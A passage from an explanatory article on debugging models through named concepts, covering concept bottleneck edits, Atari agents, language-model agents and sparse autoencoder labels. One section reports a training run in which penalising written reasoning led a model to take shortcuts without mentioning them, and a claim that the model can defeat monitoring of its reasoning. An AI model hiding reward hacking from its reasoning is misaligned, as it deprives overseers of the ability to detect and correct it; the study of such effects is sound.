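Deletion alone made the models with named concepts much worse. Enouen and Galhotra suspect that these models, which used only 10 to 30 concepts, had relied so heavily on the shortcut that they had learned little else. The patch models had 100 to 200 concepts, so they had more left to use after a deletion. In both kinds of model, the remaining concepts can also carry part of the deleted information.

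Ordinary retraining uses the same skewed pictures, so the model tends to learn substitutes for the concepts it lost. "Forest" and "tree" dropped out of the five main concepts for land birds, and "bamboo" entered. For cats, "bedroom" replaced "bookcase".

The new method, CBDebug, changes how much each training picture counts. It records how strongly every picture activates the deleted concepts and pairs these activations with the picture's label. It then makes a second set of pairs by shuffling the labels, which breaks any link between background and bird, and trains a small classifier to tell the two sets apart. If the classifier gives a pair the probability $\eta$ of coming from the shuffled set, the picture gets the weight

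$$u = \frac{\eta}{1-\eta}$$

A picture of a water bird on land looks like a product of shuffling, so it gets a higher weight. With one student's deletions, the average weight was 7.1 for these pictures and 0.6 for pictures of water birds on water. CBDebug also mixes images of the unwanted concepts into pictures with low weights, without changing the labels, and then retrains the model.

The gains range from 5 to 26 points but vary a lot between runs. For the bird model with named concepts, the standard deviation was 16 points. For that model, reweighting without the mixed-in images did slightly better (55.6%).

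The students also had help that the robot's engineer lacks. Their instructions explained shortcuts, using the example of a model that recognizes wolves by the snow behind them, and the researchers had put some likely shortcuts on the list of named concepts. GPT-3.5, a language model, did about as well as the students. Its deletions raised worst-group accuracy on the birds to 58.3%. On photographs of people with blonde or dark hair, where the shortcut was gender, they raised worst-group accuracy from 8.7% to 51.3% but lowered average accuracy from 76.2% to 68.7%. After this repair, the main concepts for dark hair no longer included "male face", but they did include "granite", "mirror" and "house".

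Shortcuts such as bamboo don't seem to have been easier to recognize and reject when they were named than when they were shown as pictures. Students who inspected the same patch model agreed on 97.9% of its concepts for birds and 82.4% for cats and dogs. For named concepts, agreement was 51.4% and 44.8%. This is an imperfect comparison because the two kinds of model had learned different concepts.

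Deletion also works only if the shortcut is a separate concept. The delivery robot's sensitivity to brightness is part of `distance_to_person`, and if the engineer deletes that concept, the robot no longer stops for people.

### When a correct edit makes the answer worse

Suppose the robot computes a hazard score by adding 1 for a wet floor and 3 for an object on the floor. It slows down at a score of 1 and stops at 3 or more. "Floor wet" is a named concept but "object present" is not, so the network stores information about objects in one unnamed number, $Z$. Training has produced an odd code in which $Z$ is 0 if "floor wet" and "object present" have the same value and 1 if they differ. The last stage infers whether an object is present by comparing $Z$ with the predicted value of "floor wet".

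One day the floor is wet and nothing is lying on it, but the model predicts a dry floor.

| | Floor wet | $Z$ | Object, as decoded | Hazard score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 1 | – | 0 | 1 |
| Model's prediction | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After the engineer's correction | 1 | 0 | 1 | 4 |

Before the correction, the robot drives too fast over a wet floor. The engineer then changes "floor wet" to its true value, but $Z$ does not change, and the robot stops for an object that doesn't exist. The error in the score grows from 1 to 3.

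In *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models*, Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) use this construction to prove that Espinosa Zarlenga's two conditions for benign leakage don't make corrections safe. If the two facts are independent and each is true half the time, the code exactly meets the condition on where information sits and nearly meets the other, that the unnamed part supplies whatever the concepts leave out. If the model gets a concept wrong in 1% of cases, the shortfall is only 0.08 bits. Yet the harm has no upper limit, since an object could just as well add 30 to the score.

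Espinosa Zarlenga's training penalty would discourage this code, because it penalizes wrong answers after a program has corrected every concept. But a person facing 50 concepts will correct only a few, and the penalty doesn't cover partial corrections. Verghese and colleagues measured the effects of partial correction in bird models with 50 named attributes and a side channel. They chose 80 different sets of attributes and corrected each model's attributes one by one in 512 random orders.

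With the penalty, correcting all 50 attributes slightly lowered the average loss. But in 91.2% of the orders, the loss was at some point higher than before the first correction. The researchers then added a second penalty, which applies whenever one more correction raises the loss:

$$\big[\,\ell_{S \cup \{i\}} - \ell_S\,\big]_+$$

Here $\ell_S$ is the loss after correcting the concepts in $S$, $i$ is the next concept, and the brackets set negative values to zero. The share of harmful orders fell to 51.4%, and species accuracy hardly changed (78.11%, compared with 78.21%).

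The 91.2% includes every order in which the loss rose, however slightly, and the largest rise averaged only 0.0054. In models trained without either penalty, correcting all the attributes raised the loss by 0.0198. But these are averages over many pictures, so a single correction can do far more damage. The harm also tended to be greater when the named attributes left more of the answer unexplained, which is when designers most want a side channel.

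### Corrections on unfamiliar inputs

The unnamed part can also go wrong by itself. Suppose the floor is dry and empty, and glare from a window changes $Z$ from 0 to 1. The robot decodes an object and stops. The value of "floor wet" is already correct, so the engineer has no named value to correct.

Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning*, found this problem in concept embedding models. Correcting a concept in these models only selects one of its two vectors. The model computes both vectors from the image, so a noisy image produces noisy vectors. Even after a program had corrected every concept, the models were significantly less accurate on noisy images than on clean ones.

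Plain concept bottleneck models don't have this problem. A correction writes a fixed value, such as 1, into the bottleneck, so once every concept has been corrected, the final layer receives the same numbers from a noisy picture as from a clean one. Accuracy is then the same for both, although an incomplete set of concepts still limits it. So the extra capacity that improves accuracy on familiar inputs can make a model harder to correct on unfamiliar ones.

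Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues propose a compromise called MixCEM. Each concept has a fixed vector $\bar{c}_i$, to which the model adds a part $r_i(x)$ that depends on the image $x$:

$$c_i = \bar{c}_i + \big(1 - H(\hat{p}_i)\big)\, r_i(x)$$

$H$ measures the model's uncertainty about the concept, from 0 to 1. At a predicted probability of 0.99, the image-dependent part keeps 92% of its strength, and at 0.5 it vanishes. The protection depends on the model being less certain about unfamiliar pictures, as it was in the noise tests. The robot would get little protection if the model were confident that a bright corridor contained a person.

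On noisy animal pictures with few named concepts, MixCEM's accuracy after corrections was up to about 48% higher than that of concept embedding models. It also did better on a test by Koh and colleagues, in which each bird species was pasted onto one kind of background for training and a different kind for testing. After a program had corrected every concept in an incomplete set, MixCEM scored more than 10 points higher than a rival model trained with simulated corrections.

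Without corrections, corrupting 5% of the pixels reduced the share of birds identified correctly from about 74% for both models to 29.7% for MixCEM and 24.1% for the concept embedding model. Corrections help only if the person making them can still recognize the concepts in the degraded picture.

### Repairing a network without named variables

Koh and colleagues doubted that anyone could make such corrections in an ordinary network. They trained simple classifiers, called probes, to read the bird attributes from the network's internal numbers. The probes were wrong about 9% of the time, compared with 3% for concept bottleneck models. They also wrote that, even with a good probe, it was unclear how to change the network's numbers to alter only one concept.

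Laguna, Marcinkevičs and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Concept Bottleneck Models*, offer a way to do it. They train a probe $q$ on a small set of examples with concept labels. When a doctor supplies the findings $c'$ for an x-ray, a program searches for new internal numbers $z'$ that agree with those findings according to the probe but stay close to the original numbers $z$:

$$\min_{z'} \; \lambda\, L\big(q(z'),\, c'\big) + d(z, z')$$

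$L$ measures disagreement with the findings, and $d$ measures distance from the original. The rest of the network then computes the diagnosis from $z'$. The researchers can also fine-tune the network so that it responds better to such edits.

On chest x-rays, the fine-tuned networks responded better to corrections than concept bottleneck models did. Laguna and colleagues measure this response as the drop in a model's loss after an edit. That drop doesn't by itself show which kind of model was more accurate once corrected, and a model that starts with a larger loss has more room to improve. The method also takes its names from the probe, so a wrong probe would mislead the doctor just as a wrong concept would. Still, the experiment shows that a person can correct a decision in named terms even if the decision doesn't pass through named variables.

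In *Intervening in Black Box*, Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2025) aim for a lasting repair. They find the classes that a network often confuses, such as two kinds of flower, and train a small concept model to imitate the network on those classes. A program deletes the concepts that contribute most to wrong answers. They then train the network to match the edited concept model on the confused classes and to reproduce its own earlier answers on the rest.

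Deleting the chosen concepts raised accuracy in every test, by 0.17 to 2.64 points. In six of these tests, Xiong and colleagues deleted random concepts instead, and accuracy still rose by 0.30 points on average, compared with 0.72 for the chosen concepts. About two fifths of the gain in those six tests therefore didn't depend on finding the right concept.

The names in this method can also be wrong. In one example, the network misclassified a sword lily as a bougainvillea, and the repair reduced its reliance on a "prominent spadix in the center of the flower". Neither flower has a spadix, the fleshy spike of an arum. The edit may have weakened a real cue at the centre of the flower, but an engineer who took the name literally would look for the wrong thing.

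Engineers can also reduce a model's reliance on shortcuts without using concepts. Enouen and Galhotra tested two such methods on their patch models. One had no useful effect. The other, Learning from Failure, reweights the training pictures using assumptions about how models learn shortcuts, without human inspection. It raised worst-group accuracy from 71.9% to 75.4% on birds, where CBDebug reached 79.4%, and from 52.4% to 56.0% on cats and dogs, where CBDebug reached 57.3%. The students' judgements thus added four points on birds and about one on cats and dogs, where the difference is smaller than the variation between runs.

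None of these studies compares how many hours of expert work the two kinds of repair take. They also don't test concept-based repair against the most obvious alternative, which is to collect new pictures in which the shortcut fails and retrain an ordinary network on them. For the robot, that would mean filming bright corridors without people and dark ones with people. The engineer would first have to suspect that brightness was the problem, but she wouldn't need a named variable for it.

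Xie, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical, Interpretable, Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Model*, concede that the value of concept edits for debugging is "inherently difficult to assess in a systematic evaluation", because the choice of concept depends on the task and on what the user knows. They illustrate debugging with single pictures instead. In one, their model mistook a bell tower for a church because it had detected "a bell". Lowering the weight from "a bell" to "church" and raising its weight to "bell tower" corrected the answer. Those weights apply to every picture, so a first systematic test would count how many churches with bells the edited model calls bell towers.

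## Agents with explicit state: game players and language-model agents

Video games make such counts easy, because researchers can change one thing in a game and have a trained agent play it again. Games also let them test named variables over long runs of decisions instead of on single pictures. The clearest case so far of a readable state revealing an unsuspected fault comes from Pong.

### Pong and the opponent's paddle

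In Pong, a simple form of table tennis, each player moves a paddle up and down to try to hit the ball past the other. Neural networks learned to beat the game's built-in opponent over a decade ago, using the pixels on the screen. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues, 2024) describes an agent that plays Pong and other Atari games using named variables.

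Their agent starts from a list of the objects on the screen, each with a type, a current and a previous position, a size and a colour. Fixed formulas compute relations from this list, such as the vertical distance between two objects or an object's speed. The researchers then train a small neural network to choose actions from these relations, fit a decision tree to the network's choices, and let the tree play instead of the network. Every branch of the tree compares a named quantity with a threshold. In a skiing game, for instance, the agent steers right when its horizontal distance to the left flag is more than 15 pixels.

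The Pong agent won by 17 points on average, compared with 15 for a human player, so the problem was not visible in its scores. But when Delfosse and colleagues traced a decision through the tree, they saw that it depended on the vertical distance between the two paddles and largely ignored the ball. The game's programmers had made the opponent follow the ball's height with a short delay. Over 100,000 frames of play, the correlation between the height of the ball and the height of the opponent's paddle was 99.6%. An agent that lines up with the opponent's paddle is therefore nearly always in line with the ball.

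Heat maps of the pixel-based agents had highlighted the ball and both paddles, as one would hope, and so revealed no problem. A heat map shows which parts of the screen affect the agent's decision, but not how the agent uses them.

To test their suspicion, Delfosse and colleagues made the opponent invisible while it kept playing. The concept agent and the pixel agents both fell to the level of random play. However, a network may fail when the paddle is missing because the picture is unfamiliar, whatever it relied on before. A second version of the game partly addresses this objection by keeping the opponent visible but stopping it after it returns the ball. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai et al., 2025) reports that changing the opponent's behaviour also lowers performance.

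One fix was to remove the opponent from the list of objects. An agent trained without it won by 17.5 points and could also play when the opponent was invisible. Image classifiers often found another shortcut when one was removed, but the Pong agent had no substitute because nothing else on the screen moves like the ball. Agents trained with the opponent still on the list, but with an added reward for staying level with the ball, didn't rely on the opponent either.

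In this case, the tree helped the researchers with all four debugging tasks: noticing a fault behind good scores, locating it in one variable, predicting when the agent would fail, and fixing it. It also helped with the pixel agents, because the researchers could use it to work out what to hide from them. In an earlier case that Delfosse and colleagues cite, researchers found a similar fault without any readable state. Agents had learned to play a platform game called CoinRun with the coin always at the end of the level. To find the fault, somebody had to think of moving the coin, and the agents then ran past it to the end.

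### Why the names in Pong were reliable

The concept agent learned the same shortcut as the pixel agents, so named variables didn't prevent it. They only let people read the shortcut, because every name was accurate. Delfosse and colleagues took the objects from the game's memory, so the variable named for the opponent's position held the opponent's actual position.

The delivery robot has no such memory to read. Suppose a network had to find the ball in the pixels and learned to output the height of the opponent's paddle as the ball's height. On ordinary footage, its output would be off by a few pixels. The tree would show "vertical distance to ball", and the researchers would have no reason to investigate further.

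Delfosse and colleagues simulated imperfect vision by dropping 5% of the objects and adding random errors of about 3 pixels to the positions. Versions of the agent that kept the neural network for choosing actions performed well despite these errors in every game but one. However, random errors are different from a variable consistently following the wrong object. In work on robots, the concepts have to come from sensor data. Balloch's world model predicted concepts such as "grasped" or the presence of a bowl with an average accuracy of 91.9%, so about one value in twelve was wrong.

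The tree also depended on the formulas people had supplied for relations between objects. A tree that only compares single values with thresholds can't easily express the distance between two paddles, for example. When the researchers removed the relations and left only the objects' own properties, the trees did worse in six of nine games, while agents with a neural network in the last step did significantly worse in just one. If nobody has named a relation, a fault involving it may be spread across dozens of branches.

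The people who read the tree had also built it, knew the game, and were curious enough to study the opponent's movements when the tree surprised them. Nobody has tested whether other engineers would have questioned the same branch, but most of the data scientists who looked at a false spike at age 38 accepted it.

### Kangaroo and the scores on nine games

In Kangaroo, a mother kangaroo has to climb to the top floor to free her joey from monkeys. But punching monkeys on the bottom floor earns more points than climbing, so agents tend to stay there and punch. The fault is in the reward, not the state, and anyone who watches the agent play can see it.

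Delfosse and colleagues used the named positions to write a better reward. The agent earned extra for moving in the right direction on each floor, and a little for moving up. It then completed the level, which neither the pixel agent nor the unguided concept agent did. The researchers don't report training a pixel agent with this extra reward, although a reward computed from positions can train any agent. The experiment therefore shows that named positions are convenient for whoever writes the reward, but the agent might not have to base its decisions on them.

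Writing a reward in readable terms doesn't guarantee the intended behaviour. In the skiing game, the researchers first added a reward based on the distance to the two flags that the skier should pass between. The agent learned to stop between the flags and stay there, so the researchers also added a reward for speed.

The table gives average scores. "Guided" means that the researchers removed concepts they considered unimportant and, in some games, added rewards.

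| Game | Pixel agent | Concept agent | Guided concept agent | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 2,127 | 5,080 | 5,043 | 8,503 |
| Bowling | 102 | 107 | 137 | 161 |
| Boxing | 90 | 97 | 69 | 4 |
| Freeway | 33.6 | 32.8 | 32.9 | 29.6 |
| Kangaroo | 790 | 2,777 | 4,050 | 3,035 |
| Pong | 16.4 | 17.2 | 17.5 | 14.6 |
| Seaquest | 837 | 1,055 | 2,411 | 20,182 |
| Skiing | −23,004 | −23,004 | −6,530 | −4,336 |
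| Tennis | −0.9 | 2.4 | 0.0 | −8.3 |

Without guidance, the concept agent matched or beat the pixel agent in every game except Freeway, where it was barely behind. Guidance helped a great deal in Skiing and Seaquest but lowered the Boxing score from 97 to 69, perhaps because some of the concepts that looked unimportant in Boxing were important.

These results are less favourable to named variables than they look. The pixel agents had to learn to recognise objects, while the concept agents read them from memory. All the agents trained on 20 million frames, a tenth of the usual amount. The same kind of pixel agent did far better on an older, more predictable version of the games, scoring 13,297 points in Kangaroo and 10,433 in Asterix. The table supports the narrower claim that deciding from named variables reduces scores only slightly once something else has identified the objects correctly.

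### Easier games, lower scores

Blüml and colleagues, some of whom had worked on the Pong study, checked whether Pong was an exception. They built HackAtari, a collection of more than 200 altered versions of Atari games, by overwriting values in the games' memory. Most of the changes make a game easier. In the altered Freeway, where a chicken has to cross a busy road, all the cars stand still. In the altered Kangaroo, the monkeys and their coconuts disappear.

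The researchers tested trained agents on about 30 altered versions of 17 games. To check that the changes made the games easier, they recruited 128 people (134 elsewhere in the paper). Each person practised one game for 10 to 15 minutes, then played the original and one altered version for 15 minutes each. Of the 15 games covered, people did better on the altered version in 13, slightly worse in Bank Heist and clearly worse in Ms. Pac-Man, where the change was a new maze.

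Every type of agent did worse overall. The pixel agent IMPALA lost more than half its score in 10 of the 15 games, although it still averaged above expert players on the altered games. The concept agents of Delfosse and colleagues lost the least, about 20% of their score overall and less than 30% in 9 of the 15 games.

The losses in the 15 games are probably larger than randomly chosen changes would have produced, because Blüml and colleagues picked versions on which most agents did badly and on which they expected people to do well. But that selection doesn't obviously favour the concept agents over the others.

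New colours hardly affected the concept agents that work from lists of objects. This is expected if the positions come from the game's memory, as in the Pong study, because changing a car's colour doesn't change its recorded position. Most changes to how a game plays still caused large losses. Leaving a property out of the state protects an agent from shortcuts that use that property, but any variable left in can still serve as a shortcut, as the opponent's position did. A method that picks concepts by their effect on reward, like the one by Raman and colleagues, wouldn't reliably detect this shortcut, because in the original Pong the opponent's position separates good situations from bad ones nearly as well as the ball's does.

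### People who look for an agent's fault

In the studies described so far, researchers inspected agents they had built themselves. In three other studies, researchers gave outsiders explanations of agents, but they asked the outsiders to find a fault in only one of the three.

*State2Explanation* (Das, Chernova and Kim, 2023) explains an agent's moves in terms of concepts in two games, the board game Connect 4 and Lunar Lander, in which the player lands a spacecraft. The explanations significantly improved people's own play. The agent also learned faster when the researchers used the same concepts to adjust its rewards. But an explanation can teach someone to play well without showing why the agent plays badly, or even matching how the agent chooses its moves. In this system, a separate learned embedding pairs situations and moves with suitable explanations, so the agent doesn't necessarily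 base its decisions on the concepts.

Amitai, Amir and Avni (2025) set participants a debugging task in *ASQ-IT*. The agent, an ordinary neural network without named variables, drives a simulated car on a four-lane highway. The researchers planted a fault by switching to a second network whenever the car was in lane 2 and directly above another car on the screen. From then on, the agent tried to crash into other cars. Participants had to find out what triggered the change.

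Eight graduate students searched a library of recorded drives with ASQ-IT, a tool that offers menus of named conditions such as "lane 1" or "behind". Another five watched a fixed series of 40 clips that an algorithm had chosen as important and varied. Behind the menus, ASQ-IT turns each request into a logical formula. A request for clips in which the car starts in lane 1 behind another car, and stays behind one until it reaches lane 4, becomes

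$$(\text{lane1} \wedge \text{behind}) \wedge X(\text{behind}\; U\; \text{lane4})$$

where $X$ means "from the next frame on" and $U$ means "until". A program computes the conditions from the cars' coordinates and looks for stretches of the recordings that satisfy the formula.

Four of the eight students with the search tool named the exact trigger in their final answer, compared with one of the five who watched the fixed clips. Before they could test any ideas, however, four of the five students in the clips group had the right trigger among their guesses, compared with only two of the eight in the search group. Three students in the clips group then gave up the right answer for a vaguer one because they couldn't ask for the clips that would have settled it. In the search group, six students revised their first guess, and four of them improved it. One student first guessed that the car was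 speeding up to catch others, then found the trigger after nine searches and 72 clips.

With 13 participants, the difference between four of eight and one of five could easily be chance. The trigger also consisted of two conditions that were on the menu. The menus had no entry for speed, for example, so the students couldn't have searched directly for the cause if the car had reacted to its own speed. The words on the menu could also mislead. In a separate test with 38 people who had no training in logic, most errors came from two sources, one of which was mixing up "behind" and "in front of".

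Still, this is the only one of these studies in which outsiders looked for the cause of an agent's behaviour. The names that helped them described the situations in the recordings and were not part of the agent. The engineer with the 512-number robot could do the same if her logs included the time of day and the position of each stop. She could find all the stops in corridors with windows and check whether they happened in sunshine, without interpreting number 307.

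Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026) tested nearly the opposite case in *ReShap*, a readable structure with unnamed variables. They trained agents on Ms. Pac-Man, reduced each screen to 16 learned features, and fitted a decision tree that picks actions from those features. Fifty people used the tree to work out which action it would choose in four situations, and the researchers recorded their accuracy, response time and trust. The study had no comparison group and gave participants no fault to find, so it can't show whether the tree helps anyone debug the agent.

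A visible rule may explain little. One path through the tree checks that feature 13 is above 0.81, feature 7 is at most 1.97 and feature 11 is at most 20.08, and then chooses action 7. Anyone can follow these steps without knowing whether feature 13 relates to a ghost or a wall. Qian and colleagues had a language model put the path into plain words, and the resulting explanation was that the agent chose action 7 because feature 13 exceeded its threshold while the other two stayed below theirs.

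They also fitted trees for Lunar Lander, whose eight variables have physical meanings. In one path, the main engine fires if the craft is falling faster than a certain speed and turning either clockwise or only slightly anticlockwise. A person can judge whether that rule makes sense. But no participants saw this tree, so there is still no comparison that isolates the effect of names.

Some faults are visible without named variables. One of the Ms. Pac-Man agents took the same action in all 173,506 recorded situations, and its tree shrank to a single leaf. The trees can also mislead, because they imitate the agents, and an engineer debugging a tree may be looking at the tree's mistakes rather than the agent's. In Lunar Lander, one tree agreed with its agent in 78% of situations but earned only 45.6% of the agent's reward when it played. Another readable model agreed with the same agent in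 only 73% of situations but earned almost twice the agent's reward.

### Language-model agents that keep their state in text

A language model can also act as an agent. At every step, a program puts a description of the situation into the model's prompt, and the model answers with an action. The model keeps nothing from one step to the next except what the program writes into the next prompt, so an engineer can read everything that carries over, change it and run the step again. The model still computes with dense embeddings within each step.

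In *State Design Matters*, Wong, Plaat and colleagues (2026) varied how the prompt describes the situation and measured how well the agents did, but they didn't test debugging. One task was the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves three disks between three pegs without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The same information can be written as a sentence ("Peg A has disks 2, 1, and 0"), a dictionary with fixed names (`"A": [2,1,0], "B": [], "C": []`) or a matrix in which −1 stands for an empty place. The table gives the average scores of seven open models, which are small by current standards. A score of 1 means the puzzle is solved.

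| Model and billions of parameters | Sentence | Dictionary | Matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Phi3, 3.8 | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.24 |
| LLaVA, 7 | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Qwen2.5VL, 7 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 | 0.13 | 0.08 | 0.03 |
| Phi4, 14 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.36 |
| DeepSeek-R1, 14 | 0.33 | 0.45 | 0.31 |
| Llama 3.3, 70 | 0.67 | 0.27 | 0.22 |

Sentences were the safest choice. The dictionary helped two models, though only the smallest model's gain was statistically significant, and it badly hurt the largest model. In a second game, where the agent has to carry a message past an enemy, sentences again worked best for most models.

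The models' errors are more useful for debugging than their scores. A programmer who reads `"B": []` knows that peg B is empty, but LLaVA kept trying to move disks from empty pegs, and some models treated the −1 in the matrix as a disk. Every variable had a clear name and a correct value, yet the models acted as if the state were different. An engineer could tell from such a log that the model had misused a correct state, but the log wouldn't show why.

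The state itself can also be wrong. In another test, the model wrote a summary of at most 25 tokens (words or pieces of words) after each step, and the summary replaced the full history. This often helped, and DeepSeek-R1's score in the Tower of Hanoi rose from 0.46 to 0.70. But weaker models sometimes recorded events that hadn't happened, such as the agent picking up an object, and then stopped early because the task seemed complete. In a further test, DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.35 with the full history, 0.49 with its own summaries, and 0.57 when Wong and colleagues gave it a correct summary from the simulator.

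A false summary is fairly easy to debug. A program can compare a sentence such as "picked up the ball" with the simulator's record, flag the first step where they differ, and replace the sentence. It couldn't make that comparison with a dense embedding. Outside a simulator, though, someone has to supply the record of what happened.

Wong and colleagues also had models draw a small map in text before choosing an action. This raised a 32-billion-parameter model's score on an object-fetching task from 0.10 to 1.00. The researchers attribute the gains more to the drawing, which makes the model work through the layout step by step, than to the information in the finished map. A reader therefore can't assume that the model consulted the map as a person would. It is also risky to train a model on how its writing looks, because the writing is part of the computation.

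### Training on the written reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and engineers read it for signs of trouble. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied its penalty for taking shortcuts to the model's written reasoning as well. Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google cites the incident as an example of why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

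An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose that in training a model earns 10 points for taking a shortcut and 8 for honest work, but loses 5 whenever its reasoning mentions a shortcut. A shortcut it mentions then earns 5 points, honest work earns 8, and a shortcut it doesn't mention earns 10. Training reinforces whatever scores highest, so the model learns to keep taking the shortcut without mentioning it. This can happen without any intention to deceive, as long as some of the model's attempts happen to leave the shortcut out of the text and score better.

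The incident was a single run that wasn't designed as an experiment, so other differences may have contributed to the numbers. Still, they differ in the direction the example predicts, and the problem isn't limited to language models. Suppose the delivery robot's makers want fewer log entries that show stops for people, so they penalise low values of `distance_to_person` during training. If the second half of the model is also being trained, it can learn to stop the robot at a value of 1.3 metres instead of 0.4. The log then looks better, but the robot stops just as often.

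The ordinary training penalty for concepts doesn't have this effect, because it compares each value with a label that describes the input. A value of 0.4 incurs no penalty if a person is 0.4 metres away. The penalty in Google's run penalized some contents of the text whether or not they were true. A readable state can become more informative when it is trained to match the world with good labels, but training it to look harmless rewards the model for dropping the entries that an engineer needs.

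There may be a limit to how much a model can leave out of its written reasoning. The blogger thezvi reports in *Gemini 4 Argon* that the model can often defeat monitoring of its reasoning when it has a motive to, but that this hurts its performance on hard tasks. That would make sense if the model needs the text to work out hard problems, as the map-drawing models apparently did. It can do without the text on easy tasks, and shortcuts often make tasks easy.

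Engineers can create the same pressure without a formal penalty. If they read the reasoning, retrain the model, and keep the version whose reasoning looks clean, they are selecting for clean reasoning. To avoid this, they need to judge a repair by something other than the state in which they found the fault. Delfosse and colleagues did so in Pong. Once they removed the opponent from the state, no tree could mention it, so its absence from the tree didn't show that the repair had worked. Their evidence was that the agent kept returning the ball when the opponent was invisible.

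## Tests of the labels given to features inside language models

A language model can leave a shortcut out of its written reasoning, but it still computes its answer with dense embeddings, which researchers try to read directly. The robot's makers trained `distance_to_person` to match labels that people had supplied. Inside a language model, however, a variable forms first, and researchers then look for words that describe it, usually with the help of another language model.

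### From an embedding to a label

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, used GPT-4 to describe single neurons in an older model, GPT-2. Most of those neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. A few months later, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, used sparse autoencoders, whose features they considered easier to understand than neurons.

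Let $h$ be the embedding at one position in a text. The autoencoder turns it into a longer list of feature values $z$, most of them zero, and then rebuilds the embedding as $b + Dz$. Each column of $D$ is the direction of one feature, and $b$ is a constant. Training minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,\|h - b - Dz\|^2 + \lambda\,\Omega(z)\,\big]$$

where the first term measures the error in the rebuilt embedding and $\Omega$ grows with the number or size of the active features. A larger $\lambda$ leaves fewer features active and makes the copy worse.

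*DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studies an autoencoder that rewrites an embedding of 3,584 numbers inside Google's model Gemma-2-9B as 16,384 features. Feature 13256 is active on the word "state". When the model reads "the state raised taxes", the feature gets a positive value at "state", and the autoencoder adds the feature's direction, multiplied by that value, when it rebuilds the embedding.

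To label the features, the researchers collected 20 passages that activate each one, drawn from four levels of activation strength, including weak ones. They used the language model Llama 3.1 to identify what each feature's passages had in common, and GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to produce two more labels. One label for feature 13256 was "references to 'state'".

Llama then scored the labels. In a *detection* test, it reads a label and a mixture of passages, and judges which passages activate the feature. In a *fuzzing* test, it sees only activating passages with some words marked, and judges whether the marked words are the ones that activate the feature. Guessing would score 0.5. "References to 'state'" is an easy label to score because the word is either in the passage or not.

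### What a label can claim

In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) point out that a feature may predict the sentiment of a text, let researchers change the sentiment of the output, or carry the model's own decision about sentiment. The label "positive sentiment" could mean any of these, and evidence for one doesn't establish the others.

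| Claim about a feature labelled "state" | Test | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| It is active on references to "state" | Predict its activity on new passages, including near misses such as "station" | It is active on "station", or inactive on some uses of "state" |
| It makes certain words likelier in the output | Change its value, and compare with an equally large edit to another feature | The other edit has the same effect |
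| The model's own answer runs through it | Also trace the route from the feature to the answer on ordinary text | The route carries nothing until somebody edits the feature |

Detection and fuzzing test only the first row. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) made this point about GPT-4's labels. For a neuron labelled "years between 2000 and 2003", researchers can check which texts activate it. They can also ask the model for the year after a given one, swap in the neuron's value from another text, and see whether the answer changes as the label predicts. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, summarises this early work as showing that a high-scoring label doesn't necessarily predict what an edit will do.

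In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) gave Gemma-2-9B the words "In Turkey, people commonly speak", and the model gave "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 as the next word. A statistical method ranked the features by how their activity varied with the answer across many prompts. Setting the top-ranked feature to zero barely changed the probability of "Turkish". Setting the 23rd to zero was an edit only a quarter as large, but it raised the probability to 0.403, so that feature had been lowering the probability.

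Guo and colleagues chose this example after they had seen their results, but the pattern held across four combinations of model and autoencoder. When they set single features to zero, predictions based on the statistical link got the direction of the change right in 17% to 35% of cases. Predictions based on the gradient, which measures how the output responds to a tiny change in the embedding, were right in 91% to 97%. The statistical predictions did worse than chance, probably because they used only the last position in the text and so predicted no change for features active only earlier.

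They also prove that more data of the same kind wouldn't necessarily help. Suppose one number in the embedding is 0 on every text in the sample. A model that ignores this number and a model that multiplies it by 10 give the same outputs on all those texts, so you can't tell them apart from any record of activations and outputs. But if you set the number to 1, only the second model's output changes.

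Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, worked out part of a feature's effect from the model's weights, without using any text. They multiplied the feature's direction by the matrix that turns the final embedding into a score for each possible next token. One feature in Gemma-2-9B raised the scores of "freezer", "refrigeration", "ice" and other words for cold. They classed about a quarter of the features in two Gemma-2 models as favouring a coherent group of tokens, although that share depends on cutoffs they set by inspection.

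They then set some of these features to zero on the texts that activated them most. In 88% to 100% of comparisons, the score of the feature's main token changed more than it did after an equally large edit to a feature without such a group. So the weights predict an effect on the output. The other three quarters of the features may have effects that are harder to name. For example, a feature can change which earlier words the next layer attends to without favouring any particular output word.

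### When a successful edit misleads

An autoencoder never rebuilds the embedding exactly, and this can spoil an experiment. Say the embedding is (3, 1), the rebuilt version is (2.8, 0.9), and the feature contributes (2, 0). Subtracting the feature from the real embedding leaves (1, 1). Subtracting it from the rebuilt version leaves (0.8, 0.9), and if the answer now changes, the cause may be the rebuilding error and not the feature. Lamsiyah and colleagues give the edit that avoids this:

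$$h' = h + D(z' - z)$$

where $z'$ is the list of feature values after the change.

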